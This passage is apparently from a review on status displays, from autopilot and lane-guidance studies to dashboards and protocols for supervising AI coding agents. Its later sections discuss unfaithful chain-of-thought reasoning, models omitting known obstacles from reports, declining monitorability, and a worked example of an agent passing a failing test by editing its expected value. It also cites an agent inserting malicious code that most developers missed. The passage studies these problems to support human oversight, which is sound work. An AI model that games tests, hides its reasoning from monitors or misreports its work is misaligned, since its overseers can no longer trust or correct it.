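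De Winter and Dodou therefore recommend feedback that starts only when the driver strays beyond an acceptable limit. They cite learner drivers whose seat vibrated when the car was more than half a metre from the lane centre. These learners stayed in the lane better than others whose seat vibrated when the car was close to the centre. This is a reason not to use a constant signal for "all is well", though both seats switched on or off at a threshold and neither indicated how far the car was from the centre.

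Researchers in Munich and Delft, de Winter among them, later compared continuous and threshold-only guidance. Thirty-two people drove a simulator at 100 km/h on an empty road, once without guidance and once with each of four types. The simplest threshold system acted only when it predicted that the car would be more than 0.5 metres from the lane centre one second later. The other started at the same threshold but kept guiding until the predicted distance was below 0.1 metres. The two continuous systems always guided toward the centre, one twice as strongly as the other. The drivers also pressed a button whenever a red square appeared. Near the end of each drive, the guidance shut off without warning just before a curve.

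| | No guidance | Threshold only | Threshold, then back to centre | Continuous | Strong continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from lane centre | 0.23 m | 0.21 m | 0.19 m | 0.16 m | 0.14 m |
| Greatest distance | 0.77 m | 0.60 m | 0.55 m | 0.59 m | 0.55 m |
| Reaction time to the red square | 0.62 s | 0.63 s | 0.63 s | 0.61 s | 0.62 s |
| Satisfaction (−2 to +2) | 0.50 | −0.01 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
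| Greatest distance in an earlier, identical curve | 0.44 m | 0.42 m | 0.37 m | 0.34 m | 0.27 m |
| Greatest distance in the curve after shut-off | 0.46 m | 0.46 m | 0.48 m | 0.56 m | 0.68 m |

Continuous guidance kept the car closer to the centre on average, but the threshold systems prevented large errors equally well. Drivers were more satisfied with the ordinary continuous system than with the simplest threshold system, and they reacted 0.03 seconds faster with it.

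The last two rows of the table show the after-effects. Drivers with strong guidance were the most accurate in the earlier curve but the least accurate after the shut-off. The ordinary continuous system had a similar but smaller effect, and its greatest distance after the shut-off was not significantly worse than without guidance. The researchers considered the after-effects less dangerous than driving without continuous guidance, noting that even after the strong system shut off, drivers came no closer than 3.7 seconds to crossing a line, compared with 2.4 seconds when driving unaided. But the 2.4 seconds is the worst moment in more than six minutes of driving, while the 3.7 seconds comes from a single curve, in which unaided drivers stayed 5.2 seconds away.

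There were also signs of conflict between driver and machine. Some drivers pushed against the strong guidance, while others almost let go of the wheel. Both cause trouble when the force disappears, because a driver who has let go is not steering and one who has been pushing against the motor suddenly meets no resistance. Drivers who had resisted continuous guidance before the shut-off tended to veer toward the inside of the curve immediately afterwards. A busier road, with more reasons to leave the lane centre, would probably cause more such conflicts.

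The most useful finding about awareness of automation state was incidental. Drivers with continuous guidance usually noticed when it shut off, but most drivers with threshold guidance did not, and could not have, because the simplest system had been active only 2.8% of the time. When a threshold system is silent, either nothing is wrong or the system has failed. A continuous signal stops when the system fails, so drivers can detect the failure, which is useful even if the signal's other advantages are small.

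Part of the after-effect comes from the force itself, so a light or a sound that leaves the steering to the driver should cause less of it. However, de Winter and Dodou believe that people can become dependent on any added feedback, including visual feedback. A driver who always uses a display to judge the gap to the car ahead may forget how to judge it by eye.

### Calm technology and ambient displays

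While aviation researchers were trying to make signals noticeable, some computer scientists wanted them to be unobtrusive. In the mid-1990s, Mark Weiser and John Seely Brown of the research centre Xerox PARC introduced the term "calm technology" for technology that can move easily between the periphery and the centre of attention. They used "periphery" to mean whatever people are attuned to without attending to it explicitly, such as the sound of an engine while driving. This can include things in the middle of the visual field.

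Their best-known example was the Dangling String by the artist Natalie Jeremijenko, a plastic string about 2.4 metres long that hung from a small motor in an office ceiling. The motor was connected to the computer network, and each piece of data that passed made the string twitch. The string twitched every few seconds when the network was quiet, and whirled and hummed when the network was busy. People in the corridor could tell how busy the network was without looking at a screen, and anyone waiting for a slow file transfer could look up and see why. They could not tell from the string who was using the network or for what.

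Designers went on to build many such ambient displays, usually attractive objects that present information of no great urgency. There was no cheap way to evaluate them, so in 2003 Jennifer Mankoff and colleagues adapted heuristic evaluation, a method in which a few evaluators compare a design with a list of general rules. Their rules for ambient displays included presenting just enough information, using a consistent and intuitive mapping, staying unobtrusive until attention is needed, and making it easy to get more detail. In a trial on two displays, evaluators who used this list found more of the severe problems than those who used a standard list for software, and three to five evaluators found 40 to 60% of the known problems.

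The method helps find faults before anyone builds the display, but it does not measure whether people will notice the display or learn anything from it. An evaluator can judge that a mapping looks intuitive, but it takes an experiment to find that people misread the duration of a flash 17% of the time.

In 2006, Zachary Pousman and John Stasko classified ambient systems along four dimensions: how much information a system carries, how strongly it interrupts, how literally it represents its data, and how much its designer prioritized appearance. They found that most existing systems fell into four patterns, ranging from sculptures that represent a single value to screens full of text. The dimensions make some design choices easier to compare. The Dangling String and the Delft light bar both show one value, but nobody has to attend to the string, whereas the bar becomes harder to ignore as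 the error grows.

Automation state is an awkward fit for ambient displays because it can be unimportant for hours and then become urgent within seconds. The display has to interrupt more strongly as the automation approaches its limit, whether it shows the state of an autopilot or of a coding agent that a developer follows on an ambient dashboard. In their 2004 work on software for peripheral displays, Matthews and colleagues used "change blind" for a level of notification in which the display changes too gradually for anyone to notice. That level suits a lamp that represents the weather, but not a display for an autopilot nearing its limit.

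### Testing a display that asks for no attention

Researchers usually test peripheral displays by giving people a demanding main task and measuring how well they do it while the display is running. They may also count missed signals, time responses, ask about workload and track where people look. The Delft team planned to use an eye tracker partly to check that pilots were not looking straight at the light bar. Without this check, a display can get good results because people often glance directly at it.

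The instructions distort the test by leading participants to expect a signal. Whether people notice a signal depends on how conspicuous it is, how far it lies from where they are looking, whether they expect it and how much it matters to them. Imbert and colleagues describe a model of noticing that includes all four factors. In Hameed and colleagues' experiment, half of all trials contained a signal and the students answered questions about it after each trial, so they were obviously looking out for it. A pilot, however, may see an autopilot approach its limit once in a career. According to Sarter, people who expect a signal in one sense are also slower to detect it in another.

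Asking people about an ambient display has a similar effect, because the question draws their attention to it. They will probably watch it more closely afterwards, so a researcher can ask each person only one unexpected question. Researchers can also switch the display off without warning and see whether anyone notices or performs worse, as in the steering guidance study, but this too works only once or twice.

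Most experiments are too short to reveal habituation. The students in Hameed and colleagues' experiment took part for about 90 minutes, the Delft pilots were to spend at most two hours in the simulator, and the drivers drove for 37 minutes. People who notice a light in the first hour could stop noticing it after six months. Long use may also have the opposite effect, since in one study people who had owned adaptive cruise control for longer were more aware of its limits. Only tests over months of ordinary use could settle the question, but the situations the display is designed for rarely occur in ordinary use.

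Researchers repeat their signals anyway because surprising each person only once would require many more participants. Suppose that people notice an unexpected approach to a limit 80% of the time with one display and 95% of the time with another. If each person can be surprised only once, an experiment needs about 75 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is about 150 pilots in total, compared with 24 in the Delft study.

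## Status displays for AI agents at work

An AI agent runs inside ordinary software that starts it, passes its requests to tools and returns the results. This software doesn't need access to the agent's reasoning to show whether the agent is running, waiting for an answer, blocked by an error or finished. It can also list the tools the agent has called and the files it has changed, and total the time, money and tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) it has used.

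These readings show what the agent is doing and how close it is to limits such as a spending cap, but not what it is working toward. An autopilot stores its target altitude as a number, whereas a coding agent works from a request in words, and the surrounding software has no field that records how the agent has interpreted that request.

### More output than anyone can read

*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 developers who regularly run several coding agents at once, most often three. Nobody can read everything that three agents write. The paper cites an Anthropic figure of about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output for each task a user sets, and an average adult would need more than 13 minutes to read that many words. It also cites measurements in which agents produced 34 to 47 tokens a second, while people read about 5.3. At those rates, one agent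 writes six to nine times faster than its user can read, and three agents write about 19 to 26 times faster.

The developers had improvised their own displays. Ten of the 14 arranged their windows so that they could see every agent at a glance, and some watched for a spinner or a blinking dot to stop. A spinner is a poor peripheral display for this purpose because it moves while the agent needs no input and stops when the agent has a question, and people probably notice movement starting more easily than movement stopping. The developers most reliably missed errors and requests for clarification.

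### From a log entry to a yellow card

Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot, a dashboard that runs beside the developer's terminal windows. It has a row for each agent and three columns, headed Done, Running Now and Next. Each card in the grid represents a task. While an agent works on a task, its card is blue and shows the files the agent has touched and a one-line summary of what the agent is doing.

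In one example, an agent is adding retries to a program that imports data. It asks whether the program should abandon the import or skip the record when all retries fail. The question reaches the dashboard in six steps.

1. The agent writes the question in its terminal, and the agent software stores it in a small database on the developer's computer.
2. A background program reads that database every two seconds and copies new entries into a log.
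3. A small language model condenses the log into session notes and a one-line summary.
4. A larger model searches the raw log for a question, an error, a long silence or a message that the work is complete.
5. It finds the question, and ParallelPilot changes the task's status to "needs_attention".
6. The dashboard, which refreshes about every 2.5 seconds, turns the card yellow, makes it blink and displays the question.

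When the developer opens the terminal from the card and answers there, the card turns blue again. Polling and refreshing delay the card's updates by at most about 4.5 seconds, plus the time the models take. The blinking card also fixes the spinner's defect, because its movement starts when the agent needs a person's input.

However, the yellow status is less reliable than it looks because one language model sets "needs_attention" by interpreting what another has written, while the list of touched files comes from recorded events. The model could overlook a question at the end of a long message, and the card would stay blue. ParallelPilot has a stronger safeguard for completion. When an agent reports that it has finished, the card turns green and prompts the developer to check the result, and the task moves to Done only after the developer confirms it.

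### Better awareness, but no more control

Long and colleagues tested ParallelPilot with 16 developers. Each developer spent 20 minutes on each of two small software projects, using ParallelPilot for one and GitHub Copilot alone for the other, in varying order. Each project had six tickets, or requests for changes. The developers rated their experience from 1 to 7.

| | Copilot alone | With ParallelPilot |
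|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Participants who completed all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Had a clear picture of overall progress | 3.44 | 6.06 |
| Knew what each agent was working on | 4.00 | 5.06 |
| Mental effort of tracking the agents | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Felt in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
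| Interventions succeeded in redirecting the agent | 3.94 | 4.13 |
| Trusted the output | 4.50 | 4.69 |

The differences in the last three rows were not significant. The difference in knowing what each agent was working on fell just short of significance after correction for multiple comparisons (q = 0.057). Awareness therefore improved most for what a card shows directly, such as whether an agent has stopped, and less for the content of the work.

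The study cannot show how much of the improvement came from the dashboard. ParallelPilot also includes a planning tool that warns when two tickets would change the same file, and this probably saved time by itself. Participants rated their own awareness, and they knew which tool was under test. They did not have to review the code. Long and colleagues checked that completed tickets matched real changes, but completing more tickets in less time does not mean that the changes were good.

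Some participants thought the dashboard had made them less familiar with the work. Without it, they had to reconstruct what each agent was doing whenever they switched windows, and this refreshed their memory. One described "giving up my internal representation". De Winter and Dodou worried similarly about drivers who come to depend on added feedback. When asked which setup made the output easier to verify, nine participants saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose Copilot alone.

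### Evidence in dark bars, estimates in light ones

Developers who leave agents working overnight need to know how far each project has got. *Project Progress Desk* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a desktop program that gives each project one row with a name, a percentage and a bar. The dark part of the bar shows progress backed by evidence, and the light part shows an agent's earlier estimate, which the program stores with its date. Other colours mark blocked projects, decisions waiting for the user and missing evidence.

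The evidence comes from the agents. One agent writes a checklist for the project and gives each item a weight. When another agent finishes a piece of work, it writes a receipt that lists the result and the supporting files. The program accepts the receipt only if its items are on the checklist, the files are in the project folder, and each file matches its recorded hash, a fingerprint computed from the file's contents. If a file changes later, the program keeps the last valid value and flags the project.

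In a simulated example, a project stands at 58.4%, made up of 47 points from receipts and 11.4 from an estimate. A set of 30 test runs counts for 30% of the project. A new receipt raises the number of finished runs from 17 to 23, which adds

(6 / 30) × 30 = 6 points

The dark part grows to 53 points, the light part stays at 11.4, and the total becomes 64.4%.

Separating the two shades avoids a problem in DURESS, where operators could mistake a calculated outflow for a measured one. But the dark shade suggests more than a receipt proves. The hash shows only that a file is the one the agent cited, so its contents may still be wrong. Six runs with the wrong settings would add the same six points as six correct runs. The weights are also an agent's judgement, although users can inspect them.

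The weights can still keep the bar from overstating progress. In one of the lab's hardware projects, all 30 component checks had passed, but the bar showed only 25% because the parts still had to be integrated and a storage fault was blocking the quality tests.

About 30 members of the lab use the program. In one workspace, 10 of the 36 projects were blocked or waiting for a decision. No user study has tested the program yet, but Ye and colleagues plan to compare it with an ordinary project table.

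### Marking old information as stale

A display can also mislead by showing the last state reported by an agent that has since crashed. Seppelt and Lee's triangle had this fault when it froze after the radar lost the car ahead. In *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026) propose a common format for reporting agents' states that directly addresses this problem.

Each agent sends a short message called a heartbeat to a server at an interval it has declared in advance. If the server receives nothing for 2.5 intervals, it marks the agent as unreachable. The agent's last known task stays on the display, labeled as stale, so the operator can still see what the agent was doing when contact ended. For example, if an agent with a ten-second interval sends its last message at 17:01:39, the server marks it as unreachable at 17:02:04. Silence is therefore informative, which it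 was not for the Delft light bar or the steering guidance that acted only past a threshold.

A crashed agent sends no heartbeats, but a stuck one may keep sending them. The protocol therefore includes an optional counter that the agent increases after every completed step, such as a tool call. If the agent has a task in progress and the counter does not change for longer than a set time, the server marks the agent as stalled. Time spent waiting for a person's approval does not count toward this limit.

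The server records a task's state separately from the agent's health, so an agent can be working normally while its task waits for approval. An agent can also report its token use and cost. If other agents repeatedly get no answer from it, the server shows their reports beside the agent's own health report so that the operator can see the contradiction. The messages never contain prompts or results, which protects confidential material but means that nobody can judge the quality of the work from them.

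The protocol is a draft at version 0.1, and no user study has tested it. Gosmar and colleagues illustrate it with a dashboard of 12 invented agents, sorted so that the ones that most need attention come first.

### What "running" leaves out

Applying the protocol's rules to five situations shows what its status labels can distinguish.

| What the agent is doing | Heartbeats | Step counter | Status |
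|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing the right bug | Arrive | Rises | Busy |
| Rewriting the wrong module | Arrive | Rises | Busy |
| Running the same failing test again and again | Arrive | Rises | Busy |
| Hanging, while a separate process sends heartbeats | Arrive | Stands still | Stalled |
| Nothing, because it has crashed | Stop | No reports | Unreachable |

The labels distinguish an agent that is working from one that is not, but the top three rows look identical. The 747's attitude indicator had the same weakness, because the wings stayed almost level while the autopilot was using up its control range. No law like the mass balance in DURESS connects the number of an agent's tool calls with the correctness of its code.

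Time and cost help when the developer knows roughly what to expect. In the interviews by Long and colleagues, a deployment that had passed ten minutes when it should have taken two or three was reason enough to look. But an agent can misunderstand a request and still take a normal amount of time. The list of touched files is more useful, because a developer who asked for a change to the login page will be suspicious if the agent is editing the billing code. To catch a wrong change in the right file, the developer needs the agent's written plan or a view of the project itself.

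A green "completed" label is also weak evidence that an agent's work can be trusted. Long and colleagues cite an experiment in which more than 100 developers worked with a coding agent that inserted malicious code, and 94% failed to detect it. Even when a monitor displayed explicit warnings, 56% accepted the code. So prompting a developer to check the result, as ParallelPilot does, may not be enough.

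### How people supervise agents

Status displays also depend on someone looking at them. According to *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers did little monitoring of coding agents in real time and relied more on reviewing their work later. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) defines real-time monitoring as watching an agent work and stepping in when needed, for instance by reading its action log or stopping it partway. The study's participants rarely did this, and the paper suggests that a key reason was how they had assigned the tasks.

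This seems to conflict with Long and colleagues' interviews, in which all 14 developers described the burden of coordinating and monitoring their agents. But those developers had chosen to run several agents at once, and much of their monitoring was checking whether an agent had stopped, so people may check an agent's status often but review its work only occasionally.

Many developers prefer to hear from an agent at set points. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. The respondents' most common concern, shared by 13, was subtle bugs that get through review, which a milestone alert would not reveal.

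A developer who returns after an agent has finished needs a usable record more than a live status. Wu and colleagues had 20 regular users of AI agents review finished runs that contained errors. Participants understood the runs better and detected more errors when they had a diagram of the agent's steps. They succeeded mainly when they compared several sources of evidence.

Status notices are harder to design for people who rely on screen readers. *Screen Reader Users in the Vibe Coding Era* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) reports on a study of 16 programmers who use screen readers, most of whom tried GitHub Copilot in their own work for two weeks. In its agent mode, Copilot repeatedly announced "Progress". When it needed permission to run a command, it announced that action was required but then went back to "Progress", so participants could not tell whether it was waiting for them. One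 participant found the notices so brief that after missing one, they had no idea what had happened.

Others found the continuous notices distracting. The notices interrupted one participant who was listening to Copilot's answer, and disturbed another who was working in a different program and wanted to hear only when Copilot needed something. A third participant liked the continuous sound Copilot played while generating a response, because they could do other work until it stopped. Anaesthetists use the pulse oximeter's beep in much the same way. Spoken notices may be more disruptive than a plain sound because they compete with the screen reader's speech. Chen and colleagues recommend a shortcut that gives the current status on demand and a "do not disturb" mode that lets through only requests for input.

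### A text log as the display

*Terminal Is All You Need* (De Masi, 2026) argues that the running text in a terminal already serves the purpose of a dashboard, so developers may not need one. The text includes the conversation, explanations of what the agent is doing and a record of every step in order, and the agent stops there for approval before making a change. Users see the exact commands the agent issues, so they do not depend on a summary. De Masi notes that competing companies have all built their coding agents around this kind of text stream.

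The popularity of terminal agents is weak evidence that they are easier to supervise. They may be popular because language models produce text, which, as De Masi argues, makes a terminal the easiest interface for an agent to operate. His paper includes no user study, but it proposes an experiment in which people oversee the same task through either a readable text stream or an opaque replay of a graphical interface. This would test whether text is easier to inspect than a replay, but not whether people can follow it while doing something else.

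For one agent that stops for approval at every change, the terminal may well be enough, because each pause brings the user back to it. With several agents, or with approvals switched off, the text scrolls past faster than anyone can read it, and people can't read it with peripheral vision. The ParallelPilot study comes close to testing whether a terminal is enough, because participants had access to Copilot's terminal in both conditions. They reported noticing far more when they also had the dashboard, but they did not feel more able to correct an agent and still had to return to the terminal and the code to do so. A developer can use a status card to choose which log to open, then read the log for the detail needed to decide what to do.

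### Thousands of agents at once

These displays are for small fleets. ParallelPilot plans for three agents by default, and Project Progress Desk fits about three dozen projects on a laptop screen. If a company ran 30,000 agents at once, each would get a square less than 17 pixels wide on a 4K monitor (about 8.3 million pixels), which is enough space to show a colour but not a file name.

People would run out of attention before the display ran out of space. If each of 30,000 agents needed a person only once a day, 1,250 requests would arrive every hour. At two minutes per request, about 42 people would have to be answering them at all times. Heartbeats every ten seconds would add up to 3,000 messages a second. Very large deployments may need special connections, which Gosmar and colleagues leave to later versions of their protocol.

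The operator of such a fleet would have to watch totals, such as the number of agents in each state, which don't show individual agents. One agent doing serious damage would be 0.003% of the fleet and would probably be counted as "busy".

A display can reveal some faults by relating totals to each other. The balance that exposes a leak in DURESS also applies to tasks, because the number of open tasks should rise by the number started minus the number that ended. If 500 tasks start in a minute and 480 end, there should be 20 more open tasks. If the agents report only five more, 15 tasks have disappeared without finishing or failing. This check would catch lost work at any scale, but not work that an agent has done badly.

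Other software will have to do some of the monitoring. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that developers already delegate routine checks to other agents, code review most of all, and step in when needed. They also do some of the supervision themselves so that they still understand the work. Under the proposed protocol, the monitoring agents send heartbeats too, so an operator can see when one of them fails. Gosmar and colleagues suggest restricting the permissions of the agents that the failed monitor was watching until monitoring resumes.

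## Plans and reasoning that an agent writes down

A coding agent usually writes a good deal about its own work, which may include a plan, a to-do list, reasoning before each action and a final summary. These texts are the closest thing an agent has to an autopilot's target altitude, and they are easy to display. But they are less closely tied to the agent's behaviour than a stored target is to the behaviour of an autopilot.

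### A stored target and a written plan

An autopilot's stored target determines its behaviour. If the pilot changes the target from 41,000 feet to 39,000, the aircraft descends, so a display of the target shows the cause of the descent.

A language model generates each piece of text, including tool calls, from everything in its context: the user's request, standing instructions, file contents, tool output and the model's own earlier writing. A 60-token to-do list in a 60,000-token context is 0.1% of that input. The list probably has more influence than its length suggests, but ordinary agent software does not check the agent's actions against it. The model may also do some planning inside the network that the list may not reflect.

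Suppose a user asks an agent to make the tests for a shop's program pass. One test checks that a 10% discount on a price of 100 gives 90, but the program returns 100.

| What the agent does | Result of the test | Current item on the to-do list |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the test and the checkout code | Fails: 100 instead of 90 | Fix failing test |
| Adds the discount, by mistake in two places | Fails: 81 instead of 90 | Fix failing test |
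| Changes the expected value in the test from 90 to 81 | Passes | Fix failing test |
| Ticks off the item | Passes | Run all tests |

In the third row, the agent has stopped repairing the program and started rewriting the test. The list stays the same because it changes only when the model writes a new version. The item "fix failing test" still applies, since it could mean repairing either the program or the test. Every test now passes, but the shop charges 81 instead of the intended 90.

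A record of edited files would show the change to the test, which would be a reason to look but not proof of a mistake. If the shop had raised its discount to 19%, 81 would be correct and the old test would be wrong.

### How agents produce plans and how interfaces show them

In many coding agents, the model keeps its to-do list by calling a tool. The call contains each item's text and a status such as pending, in progress or done, and the interface displays the items as a checklist. Some agents also have a planning mode, in which the model can read files but not change them and writes a plan for the user to approve. Wu and colleagues give the example of Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that displays a task's progress and the agent's current activity.

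The model writes these texts itself, so anything it leaves out is also missing from the display. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that its GPT-6.2 models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. A user who reads only the final summary might never learn that a step failed.

*Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) classifies each message about an agent's intentions by three properties. The transparency level is whether the message reveals the agent's current state, its reasoning or its future intentions. The task level is operational for an immediate action, tactical for a short sequence of actions and strategic for the overall goal. The modality is the sense that receives the message. Typical displays for a coding agent fit this scheme as follows.

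| Display | What it reveals | Task level | Modality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command now running | Current state | Operational | Text |
| Chime when the agent needs an answer | Current state | Operational | Sound |
| Reasoning before an edit | Reasoning | Operational or tactical | Text |
| Remaining items on the to-do list | Future intentions | Tactical | Text |
| Plan awaiting approval | Reasoning and future intentions | Tactical or strategic | Text |

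Everything in the table beyond the current state is text, so people need central vision to read it. Li and colleagues recommend showing the current state in real time and future intentions only when the user has attention to spare. They also warn that extra detail becomes distracting once it no longer helps people decide how far to trust the agent. They illustrate the scheme with scenarios, such as a delivery drone that beeps as it descends, but do not test the options against each other.

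The scheme classifies messages by subject, regardless of their accuracy. An autopilot's target altitude and an agent's to-do list both count as future intentions, although only the target altitude controls what happens next.

### What reasoning text leaves out

Reasoning text, or chain of thought, may not be a better guide than a to-do list, even though the model writes it just before acting, because it is not always faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as how closely the written steps match the reasoning the model actually used. Researchers cannot easily observe that reasoning, so they usually look for inconsistencies in the model's behaviour.

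In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. When the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded models during training for exploiting hints, and the models then mentioned the hints in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) adds that the models often made up justifications for the wrong answers.

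Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights are publicly available, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the reasoning in each case and compared its verdicts with those of a second procedure, which searched for telltale phrases and passed unclear cases to three other models. Both procedures gave results for five of the six hint types.

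| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second procedure |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contain an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
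| All cases | 69.7% | 82.6% |

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, individual models' faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model size was a poor predictor of the rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. A designer therefore cannot assume that a faithfulness rate from one study applies to an agent at work.

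These tests may also underestimate how informative the reasoning is. Exame describes a 2026 paper by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who found that a hint can influence the written steps even when the model doesn't mention it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed this kind of test passed other measures of faithfulness. But *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* found unfaithful reasoning without any planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it is shorter, with a different argument each time.

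Which text the display shows also matters. In a rough keyword count, Young found that the models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked them to select exactly one answer, which gave them little reason to explain it. In either case, a reader of only the final answers would have missed most of the acknowledgements.

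### When reasoning has to pass through text

Incomplete reasoning text can still help people notice that something is wrong. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, by examining its actions, outputs and other evidence. Reasoning text is one kind of evidence they can examine.

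Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons why reading a model's written reasoning might be useful: models tend to write out their reasoning even when they do not need to, and hard tasks force them to. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models, produces each token by passing information through a fixed series of layers. Results from a late layer can return to an early one only through the tokens the model writes, which become part of its next input. A long chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text, much as most people can work out 7 × 8 in their heads but need paper for 4,738 × 6,291.

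Models can do a growing amount of reasoning without writing it down. AISI tested this with mathematics problems, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without written steps, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed only problems that would take about six. These figures are for competition mathematics and do not carry over directly to agent work. But deciding to edit a test instead of the program takes very little reasoning, and an agent could easily make that decision without writing anything about it.

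In March 2026, OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its reasoning text and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. The model's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial" and reports it at most output lengths. Much of OpenAI's evidence came from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found Astra better aligned overall than Sol.

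Newer studies suggest that the decline will continue. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, examined how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they control what they write. Models that were better at predicting text needed less written reasoning, and some changes in architecture also reduced the need for it. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could give models more control over what they write. Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect but expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, reported that many of the properties AISI tracks were weakening, some faster than it had anticipated.

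A model's architecture could make the problem much worse. A looped transformer sends information through the same layers several times before it writes a token, so it can take more reasoning steps without writing them down. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses this technique. The safety experts it interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until a model's reasoning steps were completely hidden.

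Reasoning text is still useful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that monitoring it can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. If an agent writes that it is going to change a test's expected value to make the test pass, a reader learns something that the list of edited files does not show. The reader learns much less from the absence of such a statement, because the agent may have changed the test without mentioning it.

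Displaying an agent's written reasoning to users could also make it less informative. Korbak and colleagues warn that developers might come under pressure to train the reasoning to "look safe", which could make it an even less accurate account of what drives the model. They make no recommendation for or against showing it.

### Condensing the text with a second model

Reasoning text is also too long to take in at a glance. In Young's experiment, the median length for one multiple-choice question ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens, depending on the model. A person reading at 5.3 tokens a second, the speed Long and colleagues cite, would need between two and a half and 12 minutes. An agent may write such a passage before each of dozens of actions.

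A second model can summarize the agent's text, as ParallelPilot does with its one-line summaries. The summary can also have several layers. DiLLS, a system described by Wu and colleagues, first shows the overall plan and its status, and developers can then open individual actions. Its designers had found raw logs too wordy for diagnosing faults.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a second language model score the reasoning text for legibility (how easily a reader can follow it) and coverage (how much of the reasoning needed for the answer it contains). A display could fade a summary when these scores are low, as Seppelt and Lee's triangle faded in rain. However, text that scores high on both can still be unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect what drives the agent.

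The second model introduces its own errors. In the discount example, the agent might write that the expected value looks out of date and that it will change the value to 81. The second model could easily shorten this to "Updating the discount test", which is accurate but gives a user who glances at it no reason to be suspicious.

Young's results show how much the choice of reader matters. For the hint about the professor, a phrase search found an acknowledgement in nearly every case, while Claude Sonnet 4 found one in about half. The search counted any mention of the professor, but Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. Two summarising models with slightly different instructions could likewise give different accounts of the same agent. Length also causes errors. Young cut the reasoning texts to 4,000 characters for the three judging models, or about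 1,000 tokens at four characters each. The wordiest model's median was 3,818 tokens, so the judging models would typically have received only about a quarter of its text.

More text does not always help the second model either. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one leading model to review another's actions and reasoning text. Exame reports a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's work for violations. It missed 19% of them when it had only the record of actions, and 51% when it also had the full reasoning. OpenAI's system card gives neither the number of records nor an explanation, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The reasoning may have made the violations sound justified, which could also happen to human readers. AISI has also raised the risk that models from the same family have similar blind spots.

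Even a fairly accurate second model would produce many false alarms if agents rarely stray. Suppose it summarizes 1,000 runs, the agent strayed in 20 of them, and the model misses 5% of the real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the normal ones. It would flag 19 of the 20 real cases and 49 of the 980 normal ones, so only 28% of its warnings would be right. A user who found nothing wrong after most warnings would probably start to ignore them.

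A safer design puts the summary next to facts the software has recorded itself. In the example, the card could show "Updating the discount test" with the name of the edited file and the change from 90 to 81. The user can then check the second model's summary without reading the whole log, and needs that model mainly to decide where to look. Project Progress Desk similarly uses dark and light bars to separate evidence from estimates.

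### Holding an agent to a fixed plan

Another approach gives the plan more control over the agent. The agent writes a plan, the user approves it, and the software carries it out step by step. A display of the plan reveals more when the software enforces more of the plan.

| Arrangement | What happens if the agent departs from the plan | What the display can show |
|---|---|---|
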